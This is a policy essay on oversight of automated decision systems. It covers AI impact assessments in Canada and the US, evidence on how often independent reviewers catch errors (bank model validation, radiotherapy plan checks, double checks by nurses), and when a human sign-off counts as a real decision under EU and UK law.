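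Much of the supporting evidence, such as the bias tests, is not public. Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticised an earlier Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews because its yes-or-no questions left no room to elaborate. The 2025 amendments helped by adding more detailed questions and more space for explanation, but most of the form is still boxes to tick.

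### The American version

M-25-21, the US memorandum on federal AI, classes each use as either high-impact or not, without a points score. OMB lists purposes that it presumes to be high-impact, such as traffic control and the medical functions of medical devices. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition of high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

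The impact assessment must cover data quality, costs, a reassessment schedule, and possible effects on privacy and civil rights, in addition to the purpose, the reviewer's comments and the signature. It must consider the effects of not using AI as well as those of using it, so the agency has to consider at least one alternative. OMB does not ask agencies to explain why they chose particular weights or thresholds. Agencies must document the assessment but need not publish it. The public sees the agency's entry in an annual inventory of AI uses and summaries of certain decisions.

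| | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the full requirements | A score | A definition and a list of presumed cases |
| Reviewer | Preferably from outside the department | Someone in the agency who did not develop the system |
| Published | The assessment, and the review or a summary from level II | Inventory entry, and summaries of determinations and waivers |

A chief AI officer can waive a requirement, including the independent review, for a particular system only by finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The National Law Review reports that the National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances". Small,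 temporary pilots are exempt from the requirements if the chief AI officer certifies them.

When the April 2026 deadline passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 high-impact uses in service, and had retired four others or moved them back to development. The Department of Labor had one high-impact use, a program that removes personal details from text, and said it met all the requirements. The State Department had provided no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had neither posted an updated inventory nor replied. Homeland Security's uses include an app with which agents identify people from photographs during law enforcement operations.

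FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The Department of Energy had one, for a document search tool at Los Alamos that it did not class as high-impact. Agencies had an easier way to avoid the requirements than getting a waiver, so the small number of waivers does not necessarily show that they were complying.

### Gaps in the published records

Das and colleagues linked entries for the same AI uses across the federal inventories for 2023, 2024 and 2025. Of 272 uses that agencies had classed in 2024 as affecting rights or safety, 44 were no longer in the high-impact category in 2025. For most of these, the agency gave either no reason or a template sentence. This is partly because the form required a written justification only from agencies that chose "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", and not from those that chose plain "not high-impact".

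A waiver required a written finding, a report to OMB and a yearly renewal, while reclassification could take a single word. Many of the 44 changes may have been right, especially as OMB had merged two older categories into one, but nobody can tell which from a template sentence. Das and colleagues propose that agencies give a reason for every reclassification. This would take very little work.

They also looked at four questions that agencies had to answer for the same uses in both 2024 and 2025. One agency supplied 89% of the answers that were new in 2025, and another accounted for 84% of those that disappeared. So the completeness of a record depended more on the agency's habits than on the system. Fewer than one in five high-impact uses had established training for operators. Entries often named who could correct an output, but rarely explained how officers weighed it against other evidence.

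Even finding the earlier reason can be hard. The 2024 file had no identification numbers, and neither did 704 entries in the 2025 file, so the researchers had to match many entries by their titles and descriptions. If an agency can replace last year's explanation without any record of the change, it has not really committed to that explanation. The city should keep a dated copy of every version of its record.

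These figures mostly measure completeness, but a complete entry can still be false. Checking accuracy requires someone who can compare the entry with the system it describes. The US Government Accountability Office came closer to checking accuracy when it reviewed 20 agency inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15.

Canada's register of federal AI systems has similar gaps. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read all 409 entries and found much about technical capabilities but little about staff discretion, training or how officials deal with uncertainty. They warn that such registers could become a "performative compliance exercise". Still, even an incomplete public record gives critics some evidence to use. According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), only 18% of countries require any disclosure of government AI systems.

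### Does having to explain improve the choice?

The strongest objection to written justification is that people choose first and find reasons afterwards. An engineer who already prefers schedule C can always write a paragraph defending a seven-day limit. If that is all the engineer does, the city gets a written justification for a choice that the engineer didn't think through carefully.

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock reviewed psychological research on how people think when they expect to have to explain their decisions. They found that this expectation helps only under certain conditions. People think more self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also be well informed, and more interested in how they decided than in what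 they decided. People who learn that they must explain a decision only after committing to it tend to put their effort into defending it. Those who know the audience's views tend to drift towards them.

The objection is therefore right about many real forms. When a department completes an assessment just before launch, it has already spent the money, and its staff know that managers would like the answer to be "moderate impact". For this reason, it makes sense that Canada also requires the questionnaire at the start of design, although the public sees only the later version.

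In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Participants did a simulated flying task with a computer aid that was sometimes wrong. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems that the aid had failed to flag, and followed it less often when it was wrong. But in an earlier experiment with professional pilots, *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling pilots they would have to account for themselves made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway did check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people, and it is much harder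 for an institution to make people feel responsible than to demand a justification from them.

What people have to answer for also matters. The head of highways may be accountable for the process, which means showing that she considered the right evidence and alternatives, or for the result, which means answering for what happened on the road. In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Simonson and Staw gave people a failing investment and asked how much more money to put into it. Those who expected to be judged on how they made the decision put less into the failing option than those who expected to be judged on how it turned out. A person who will be judged on the result has a reason to keep hoping that the first choice will succeed.

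Judging the process is also fairer when luck affects the outcome, since a patch may fail on day three under a sensible limit or last 12 days under a reckless one. But an official who answers only for the process can follow every step and stop caring whether the roads are safe. The American signature partly guards against this, because the signer accepts the risk itself and not just the paperwork. The city needs to judge the official's reasons when she signs and, when the record comes up for renewal, check how the patches held.

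A reason given after a choice was made can still be useful if others can test it. The immigration department may have already chosen its decision tree when it argued that the tree was easier to explain. Even so, someone with access to the data could build one of the alternatives and measure how much accuracy the department gave up. Others can also test an engineer's claim that patches last about a week, whatever the motive behind it. The city can make late reasons easier to spot by having the engineer enter the reason for each limit before any contractor submits a schedule, and by recording the date. If the reason for the seven-day limit is dated after B's price arrived, the reviewer should ask to see the patch data.

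## How many errors does an independent review catch?

A reviewer who asks for the city's patch data may misread it, or may find a mistake that nobody acts on. Radiotherapy researchers have planted mistakes in treatment plans to measure how often reviewers notice them. Whether anyone acts on a finding depends on the reviewer's standing, which bank supervisors have tried to define.

### What US bank supervisors ask of a reviewer

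In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their financial models. In April 2026 they and a third regulator replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance's main idea for reviewers is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts with enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed.

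A review can fail if the reviewer lacks expertise, independence or authority. An engineer from a neighbouring council would be an expert and independent reviewer of the city's repair scheduler, but her review would achieve little if the head of highways could ignore her comments. The city's chief auditor would be harder to ignore but may not know how long a road patch should last.

The supervisors also say that the quality of a review depends on its rigour and effectiveness rather than on the reviewers' place in the organisation. This seems right, since a separate department can do careless work. But rigour is harder for an outsider to check than the reviewers' position, because judging it means repeating part of the review. Canada's advice to prefer outside reviewers for government systems gives more weight to the reviewers' position.

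Review should normally come before a model's first use. A bank with an urgent business need may use the model sooner, but it should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, explain them to the people involved, and consider controls such as restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

The guidance is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It leaves out generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so banks have to work out their own controls for those. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, the OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic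 AI.

The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic calculations, "such as those found within spreadsheets", and rule-based programs with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It probably doesn't cover the city's weighted sum. On a hasty reading, it also wouldn't cover some of the arithmetic that went wrong at JPMorgan Chase in 2012.

### JPMorgan approves a risk model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. Its London traders built up a huge position in credit derivatives, which are in effect bets on whether companies will repay their debts. The press later called the affair the "London Whale". The bank capped the value at risk (VaR) of such positions, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose in a day in ordinary markets. At the 95% confidence level the bank used here, losses should exceed the estimate on only about five days in a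 hundred.

According to the Senate Subcommittee's *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the traders' purchases on 16 January 2012 took the office over its limit of $95 million and the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The bank stayed over its limit for four days. The chief executive and the chief risk officer then approved a temporary limit of $140 million, to last until a new VaR model was ready, when the bank could have told the traders to sell. Staff expected the new model to cut the office's VaR figure by 44%.

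The analyst who designed the new model worked with the traders and had never designed a VaR model before. His supervisor, who oversaw the trading, told him to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The Model Review Group, in the bank's risk division, found operational and mathematical problems and asked the developers for plans to fix them, with completion dates. The developers set no dates and never completed the fixes, but the group approved the model on 30 January. The office's measured risk immediately fell from $132 million to $66 million, although its positions were the same.

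The traders used the extra room to expand the portfolio. Its face value tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013), a letter from the subcommittee's chair to bank regulators. In May the bank found that the new model understated risk and went back to the old one. Staff had been typing trading data into spreadsheets by hand, which introduced errors, and the formulas linking the spreadsheets also had problems. The losses eventually passed $6.2 billion.

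The reviewers were reasonably good at noticing problems, but they could not make anyone fix them. The OCC later examined the bank and found that the review group could not get documents it had asked for, that the bank was using 40 VaR models the group had rejected, and that the group lacked "stature". SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months when the group approved the model.

The case also supports the supervisors' doubts about organisation charts. In 2009, under pressure from regulators, JPMorgan had the investment office's senior risk officer report to the bank's chief risk officer instead of to the head of the office he was supposed to check. He later told the Senate Subcommittee that the change had "not really" made any practical difference.

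The bank also had warnings. At the end of February 2012, a different model developed by the bank's central research team estimated that the office could lose $6.3 billion in a very bad year. A senior risk manager in the office called the result "garbage".

### From prescription to treatment plan

One bank's failure is weak evidence of how often reviewers notice errors. Radiotherapy provides better evidence because the same kind of review happens before almost every course of treatment, and researchers can insert errors into practice plans and count how many the reviewers find.

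A doctor prescribes a total dose of radiation, measured in gray (Gy), and the areas that should receive it. In an automated system, someone types these into a form, along with the safety margins to add around the target because organs move and patients lie in a slightly different position each time. The software then outlines the target and the nearby organs on a CT scan and computes how the machine should deliver the dose.

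The prescription and the margins are declared parameters, and the treatment plan is the output. A medical physicist who did not make the plan carries out the independent review before the first treatment.

### Twenty prostate plans

Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, tested this arrangement on a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant, which they are developing for clinics in poorer countries. They used it to make plans from the CT scans of 20 former prostate patients, ten typical and ten deliberately difficult. In five cases they typed in a wrong prescription, a wrong margin or both. Five physicists from one hospital, with three months to ten years of experience, reviewed all 20 plans.

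The physicists had the standard instructions for prostate treatment, including the correct dose and margins, but not the form on which someone had typed the actual values. The researchers assumed that a busy reviewer might never look at that form. They also told the physicists to assume that a doctor had already reviewed each plan, as would happen in a clinic, and did not say they were interested in margins.

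There were two phases of ten plans each. In the second, the software added the label "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" to each target's name.

| | Wrong prescription | Wrong margin |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error | 66 Gy to the prostate instead of 60 Gy | 3 mm all round, instead of 4 mm at the back and 6 mm elsewhere (5 mm for lymph nodes) |
| Physicists who caught it, phase 1 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
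| Physicists who caught it, phase 2 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Correct entries wrongly flagged | None | 6, 11 and 14 out of 16, by the three who checked margins |

Court and colleagues put the detection rate for wrong prescriptions at 80%. They count two wrong prescriptions in the second phase, but their list of entered values shows only one, which would make the rate 7 out of 10. Either way, the physicists caught most of the wrong doses and raised no false alarms.

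The physicists did much worse on margins. Two did not comment on margins in any plan and so missed all four errors. The other three caught all four, but rejecting every plan would have done the same. Only 12 of their 43 objections to margins were right, and the one who objected most often did so for 18 of the 20 plans.

The label "NonStandardMargin" in the target's name made no difference. Reviewers seem to have paid little attention to it, possibly because they did not expect to find that information there. Their years of experience made no visible difference either.

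A dose is much easier to check than a margin. To check the dose, a physicist compares one number with another, but a margin appears in the finished plan only as the gap between two irregular three-dimensional shapes. Two of the physicists measured that gap by hand on the screen, and the third redrew the margins with the reviewing software. That software draws margins slightly differently from the software that made the plan, so correct margins looked wrong. Two systems can reasonably be expected to agree only to within about a millimetre, and the planted error at the back of the prostate was just one millimetre.

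The plans with wrong margins passed the usual test. The instructions said that 98% of the prostate target should receive at least 57 Gy. In these plans, 98% of the target typically received at least 59.0 Gy when the researchers measured the dose on the target the software had used, but only 56.2 Gy on the target it should have used. The software had followed the form, and a reviewer who checked the result against the same wrong target would find no error. The city's auditor would likewise miss a mistyped safety weight if they used it to recompute the schedule totals.

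Court and colleagues then added a third phase, in which they put a reference outline 5 mm outside each target in the first ten plans and asked the physicists to look again. False alarms did not decrease. One physicist who had previously ignored margins began to flag them after the researchers drew attention to the subject.

Five reviewers and five faulty plans are too few to establish a percentage, and the study left out the doctors and therapists who would also see a real plan. Its main conclusion, that a clinic cannot rely on this review to catch wrong margins, still seems sound. The participants' first suggestion was to give each hospital default margins so that people don't type them at all. Their second was an alert that appears as soon as someone changes a default. They ranked warnings in the user guide last because many people do not read it.

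### Checking the form instead of the plan

Reviewers do better when they can compare what someone entered with what the doctor ordered. Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, had four trainee doctors compare prescriptions with the forms for the same planning system. They caught 75% of the planted errors. Two missed a wrong choice of lymph nodes, and all four complained that too much was crammed into a list on the form. The researchers redesigned the form, and five new trainees caught all the errors.

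In these tests, however, physicists who reviewed the outlines on the scans did not notice that ten slices were missing from the outline of the treatment target. They said afterwards that they were not used to being responsible for outlines. Similarly, two of Court's five participants evidently did not regard margins as part of their job. In the same tests as the physicists, one radiation therapist checking CT scans named the planted errors aloud and explained why they were dangerous, but then got distracted and approved all the scans.

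### Could have caught, did catch

The most commonly quoted figure for physics review, 63%, comes from Ford and colleagues' *Quality Control Quantification (QCQ)* (2012), which drew on 4,407 incidents that staff at two clinics reported between 2007 and 2010. The researchers took the 292 potentially serious incidents and 30 minor ones, and judged which of 15 common checks could have detected each. A physicist's review before treatment could have detected 63%. No other single check reached 50%, but seven checks together could have detected 97%.

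These are estimates of the errors a reviewer could find if they missed nothing detectable. Later authors have sometimes reported them as errors that reviewers did find, which is a much stronger claim.

Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, examined three years of potentially serious near misses at one institution. They identified 125 that had passed through the physics review and that the review could have detected. It had detected 47 of them, or 38%. The true rate may be lower, because errors that nobody noticed would not appear in the records.

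Planted errors avoid that problem. In *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018) put 17 errors into six mock patient charts and gave them to eight physicists. At least six physicists reviewed each chart, which gave 113 chances to catch an error. The physicists caught the error in 67% of these (95% confidence interval 58% to 75%). A later article describes the plans as containing 113 errors, which makes the study sound much broader than it was.

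Detection rates for individual errors varied widely around the average. When the planned dose differed from the prescription, the physicists caught the error 92% of the time, close to what Court and colleagues found. They caught a misplaced treatment centre point 38% of the time. Nobody caught a plan based on the wrong CT scan, but so few people reviewed one that the true detection rate could be as high as 39%.

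| Study | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | Reported incidents that physics review could have detected | 63% |
| Gopan and colleagues, 2016 | Real, detectable errors that went through physics review | 38% |
| Gopan and colleagues, 2018 | 113 chances to catch 17 planted errors | 67% |
| Court and colleagues | Wrong prescriptions in automated plans | 80% |
| Court and colleagues | Wrong margins in automated plans, ignoring false alarms | 60% |

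Doctors reviewing plans as a group do not seem to do better. The survey *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* describes a study in which group reviews missed 45% of simulated errors.

Reviewers probably perform worse in ordinary work than in these tests. A quarter of Court's plans were faulty, and a reviewer who finds two mistakes in the first ten plans will look hard at the next ten. In a clinic, a physicist may check several plans before meeting a significant problem, according to the American Association of Physicists in Medicine's *Simulated Error Training for the Physics Plan Review*. It offers mock plans with planted errors so that physicists can practise on mistakes they seldom see. The city could do the same by occasionally sending its reviewer a set of weights with a deliberate mistake, which would also let the city measure its own detection rate.

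### Checklists and automatic checks

Checklists seem to help reviewers catch more errors. In *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022), eight physicists reviewed ten automated plans, five of them faulty, in their usual way. After a two-week break, they reviewed ten more with a 90-item checklist. They caught 27 of 40 errors (68%) without the checklist and 35 of 40 (88%) with it. Detection rose from 25% to 75% for doses that were too high or too low overall, and from 50% to 100% for target coverage that did not match the prescription.

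Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the same people did both rounds in the same order. Most of them said the list was too long. The researchers cut it to 18 items and tested it on 14 trainee physicists, this time assigning them at random to work with or without it. Those without the list caught 53% of errors and those with it caught 70%, but with so few trainees the difference could have been chance (p = 0.08).

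Software can go through such a list without lapses in attention. *Optimizing efficiency and safety in external beam radiotherapy* (Liu, Bush and colleagues, 2019) describes a program built at Stanford that planners ran before the doctor saw a plan and physicists ran again afterwards. It began with 24 checks and had 89 after nine months. Reported planning errors fell from 16.1% of plans to 4.1%. In a small comparison, physicists found five errors in the ten plans prepared without the program and one error in the ten prepared with it, and took about half as long to review the plans prepared with it.

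*Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document* (Xia, LaHurd and colleagues, 2020) describes a program at the Cleveland Clinic that planners have to run before they can prepare the plan report. After the clinic adopted the program along with checklists and standard documents, reported errors fell from 3.4% of plans to 1.5%, and serious errors and near misses fell from 0.6% to 0.1%.

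Both are before-and-after comparisons that rely on staff to report errors, so some of the improvement may come from other changes or from people reporting less. But a fall in serious errors as large as Cleveland's is hard to explain by reduced reporting alone, because staff are least likely to leave serious errors unreported.

The bigger limitation is that a program finds only the kinds of error somebody thought to list. Liu and colleagues identified 101 things that a physicist should check and judged 42 of them suitable for full or partial automation. Those 42 did not include whether the doctor has outlined the right target. The Cleveland program grew from 15 checks to 27 because staff kept discovering new kinds of mistake. *Early detection of potential errors during patient treatment planning* (Lack, Liang and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team's nightly scan of planning data found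 84 errors in 2016 and that no missed errors had come to light. But if the program missed an error, everyone else quite possibly missed it too.

For a gate on declared parameters, it makes sense for software such as the city's lock to compare the loaded values with the signed ones, and for the human reviewer to focus on whether the signed values are sensible.

### What does a second reviewer add?

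If one reviewer misses too much, the obvious remedy is to add another. Take a physicist who catches 63% of errors and so misses 37%. If a second physicist is equally good and the two are independent in the statistical sense, the share that both miss is

$$0.37 \times 0.37 \approx 0.14$$

Two reviewers would let through about 14% of errors and three about 5%.

This calculation assumes that an error the first physicist missed is no harder than average for the second to catch, which is often false. Suppose half the errors in a clinic are doses that differ from the prescription, which physicists in the 2018 study missed 8% of the time, and half are plans based on the wrong CT scan, which they always missed. One reviewer would miss 54% of these errors, and multiplying 54% by itself gives 29% for two reviewers. But two reviewers would miss fewer than 1% of the wrong doses and all the wrong scans,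 so the second review would reduce the share of errors missed only from 54% to about 50%.

The general formula, for two reviewers who find the same things difficult, is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \bar{m}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(m)$$

Here $m$ is the chance that a reviewer misses a given error, $\bar{m}$ is its average over all errors, and $\mathrm{Var}(m)$ is its variance, which measures how much it differs between errors. The simple multiplication gives only the first term, so it is right when all errors are equally hard to spot and too optimistic otherwise.

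The next table shows a case where a fifth of errors are invisible to every reviewer, perhaps because the evidence is on a form that none of them receives. Each reviewer misses about 21% of the rest, so one reviewer alone still misses 37% of all errors.

| Reviewers | Errors missed, no shared blind spot | Errors missed, a fifth invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 14% | 24% |
| 3 | 5% | 21% |
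| 4 | 2% | 20% |

When reviewers share a blind spot, the third and fourth add almost nothing. Ford and colleagues found a similar limit in their incident reports, though a much smaller share of errors went undetected. Seven checks together caught 97% of the errors, and adding more did not raise that figure because none of the standard checks could have detected the rest.

Those seven checks worked as well as they did because they differed. They included a doctor's review, a pause by the therapists just before treatment, and a measurement of the radiation during treatment. The measurement can reveal a mistake that would look normal on a physicist's screen. An institution that can afford one more check should therefore usually add a different kind. For the city, that might mean sending someone to look at last month's patches instead of having a second engineer read the same spreadsheet.

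Extra reviewers also add false alarms. The most accurate of Court's three margin-checkers wrongly flagged 6 of 16 correct plans. If two reviewers with that false-alarm rate worked independently and either could stop a plan, they would stop about 61% of the correct ones. Staff who see that many good plans stopped will soon start to dismiss objections.

### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them, and the results suggest that multiplying the two nurses' miss rates gives too optimistic an estimate of how many errors get through.

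*Double Checking the Administration of Medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012), a review of the evidence, found only one randomised trial in which double checking had a significant benefit. Errors fell from 2.98 per 1,000 medicines with one nurse to 2.12 with two, so the second nurse prevented about 29% of errors. A second checker who caught 63% of the errors would have reduced the rate to about 1.1.

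Double checking did better in a simulation, *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass, Elder and colleagues, 2018), in which nurses treated a simulated patient with either a single or a double check. When a vial held the wrong drug, 54% of single nurses and all of the pairs noticed. A dose that was wrong for the patient's weight was much harder to spot, and 9% of single nurses and 33% of pairs caught it. Both results for pairs are higher than multiplying the single-nurse miss rates would predict (79% and 17%), but with only about 20 teams in each group this could easily be luck.

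Part of the gap between wards and simulations may come from what the second nurse already knows. If a colleague asks her, "That's five millilitres, isn't it?", she has an answer to agree with before she has calculated the dose. Researchers call this a primed check. In an independent check, she calculates the dose herself before comparing it with her colleague's.

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The nurses nearly always did the required double checks, but hardly any of these were independent. When a check was required, double-checked doses did not have significantly fewer or less serious errors than doses that got an incomplete check or none. Optional double checks were associated with fewer errors, perhaps because nurses chose to make them when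 they had doubts.

This is good evidence that primed checks achieve little, but weaker evidence that independent checks would achieve more. Westbrook and colleagues saw too few independent checks to tell, and neither trial compared nurses who knew the first answer with nurses who did not. The case for hiding the first answer rests mainly on the arithmetic, since a reviewer who starts from a colleague's figure is likely to repeat any mistake in it.

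The city should hide the engineers' values from the reviewer until she has written down her own, which would take little effort. Before showing her the seven-day limit, it could give her the patch records and ask what limit she would set. If she also says seven, her agreement is evidence for the limit. If she says four, the engineers have a disagreement to resolve before anyone signs. The same method works for the safety weight, provided she is also told what the ends of each scale are. The city should still tell her which settings to examine, because two of Court's physicists never looked at margins at all.

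## When does a sign-off count as a human decision?

If the reviewer would set a limit of four days and the engineers want seven, the head of highways has to choose. She can refuse until she signs the parameters. Once she signs, she is answerable for the choice and the software may issue work orders under them.

A clerk who has to sign whatever the software prints still releases the work, and will probably be blamed if a patch fails, but he decides nothing. Courts and regulators have had to work out how to tell his signature from that of someone who makes the decision, mainly because European law treats decisions made by a machine alone differently from those a person makes with a machine's help.

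### What the signer needs

EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs a means of intervening, enough information to judge the output, the freedom to override it, and "fitting intentions", meaning that they are trying to reduce the risk rather than just getting through the work. EDPS also tells organisations to allow enough time and train people. The table applies these points to the city, alongside cases that EDPS describes.

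| The signer needs | In the city | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | If she rejects the seven-day limit, the software stays locked | In 2020 the advisory group on the UK exam regulator's grading algorithm had no power to change how the regulator applied it |
| Competence | She knows roughly how long a patch lasts | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret risk scores for partner violence |
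| Time | She gets the papers days before the deadline | Social media moderators have seconds to assess what software has flagged |
| Information beyond the output | She has the patch records and the reviewer's comments | Poland's employment advisers could not easily tell whether a category suited the job seeker in front of them |
| Freedom to refuse | Nobody marks her down for sending the limits back | Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme, which recovered supposed welfare overpayments, worked to targets that put the number of debt notices ahead of their accuracy |

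The last condition is probably the hardest to secure with a rule. Robodebt staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the targets discouraged them from doing it properly, without anyone having to forbid it.

In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) set out conditions for human oversight in a list that EU institutions can use to assess themselves. Under its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, operators should be able to halt the whole system without reprisal, and should have a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks while they oversee. More than one person should independently check decisions with a high impact on someone's rights, and there should be a set way to break a tie. The EDPS says the list is not a formal test of compliance.

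### The test in European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Article 22 would not apply to the city's scheduler, which ranks schedules rather than people, but the tests lawyers have developed for it are still the fullest account of when a signature counts as a human decision.

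Organisations might try to avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by having somebody click "approve". The EU's official guidelines rule this out by requiring more than a "token gesture". The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft that the authority finalised that July, explains what the person should add. For example, an assessor may notice that a warehouse worker flagged for clocking in late had a dentist's appointment, or that a misplaced comma flagged as fraud is a typing error. If the assessor cannot take such facts into account, the decision may still count as solely automated.

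The draft also describes an interviewer who thinks a candidate lacks leadership, although an algorithm has given the candidate a 9 for leadership based on a cover letter. She may start to doubt herself, because a 9 is easier to defend in a meeting than an impression. She may give way even though she has full authority to reject the candidate and perhaps better evidence than the algorithm.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a decision can be made before a person signs off. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender grants or refuses the loan. According to the German court that referred the case,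 a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

The ruling places the duty to comply on the company that computes the score as well as the one that uses it. Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* suggests that the ruling could also apply to suppliers of scores for recruitment, healthcare and insurance. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* adds that the ruling settled an old dispute among lawyers by confirming that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, rather than merely giving people a right they have to invoke. The Court did not specify how often a company must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. A bank that follows the score in 99% of cases surely does, but it is unclear whether one that follows it in 70% of cases does too.

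Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

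A real human decision takes a case outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it makes much less difference under the AI Act. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* notes that a recruitment system may be high-risk even where a human formally makes the final decision, so an employer can't avoid the Act's duties by having someone sign off.

The UK took a different approach on 5 February 2026, when its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The counterpart for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), adds that anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person. The larger change is to the rules for solely automated decisions. Inside Privacy's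 *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the regulator's summary that the law has moved from a prohibition with exceptions "to a right of challenge with safeguards". Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that a British company can now automate a significant decision on the basis of its own legitimate interests. It must tell people about the decision and let them contest it and have a human review it.

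(The European Commission also proposed loosening Article 22. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among the member states dropped the idea.)

### Employers who thought they were deciding

The new British rules give employers less reason to pretend that a person made the decision, but some employers seem to have sincerely believed that a person did. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The employers' software scored applicants for "fit", using weights the recruiter had set for qualities such as adaptability. Most of the employers said the scores only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at them and chose who went through.

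ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a case study in which a manager sees each job candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. She was trained to review every candidate, but she reads the green candidates' answers and some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting those candidates. The regulator treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button herself.

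So one recruitment round can contain both human and automated decisions, with the human decisions going only to candidates the software let through. The decision that needed a human here was the rejection, but an employer checking its process would naturally look at the people it hired, and would find that a manager had considered each of them carefully. ICO's draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that organisations which misidentify the decision can easily be wrong about whether a human was involved at the right point.

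The ICO based this on what employers told and showed it, and its wording is cautious ("likely", "evidence suggesting"). It also cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

ICO says that designing and configuring the models that produce fit scores does not by itself amount to meaningful involvement, because it happens long before anyone applies. The same would presumably go for an official who signs the weights in any system that runs on declared weights. Her approval may be a real decision about the weights, but it does not make each later rejection a human decision. An institution that requires human approval only for the parameters should therefore assume that its individual decisions are automated, and provide whatever safeguards the law attaches to them. ICO accepts either meaningful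 human involvement in individual decisions or these safeguards, but an employer must have one or the other.

### Uber's drivers

Uber notified drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. They lost much of their income, and WageIndicator's *April 2023* records that they had no personal contact with the company about it. Uber said that staff had reviewed the algorithm's findings. A lower Dutch court accepted this, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act" and that the decisions were therefore solely automated (Turner, 2023).

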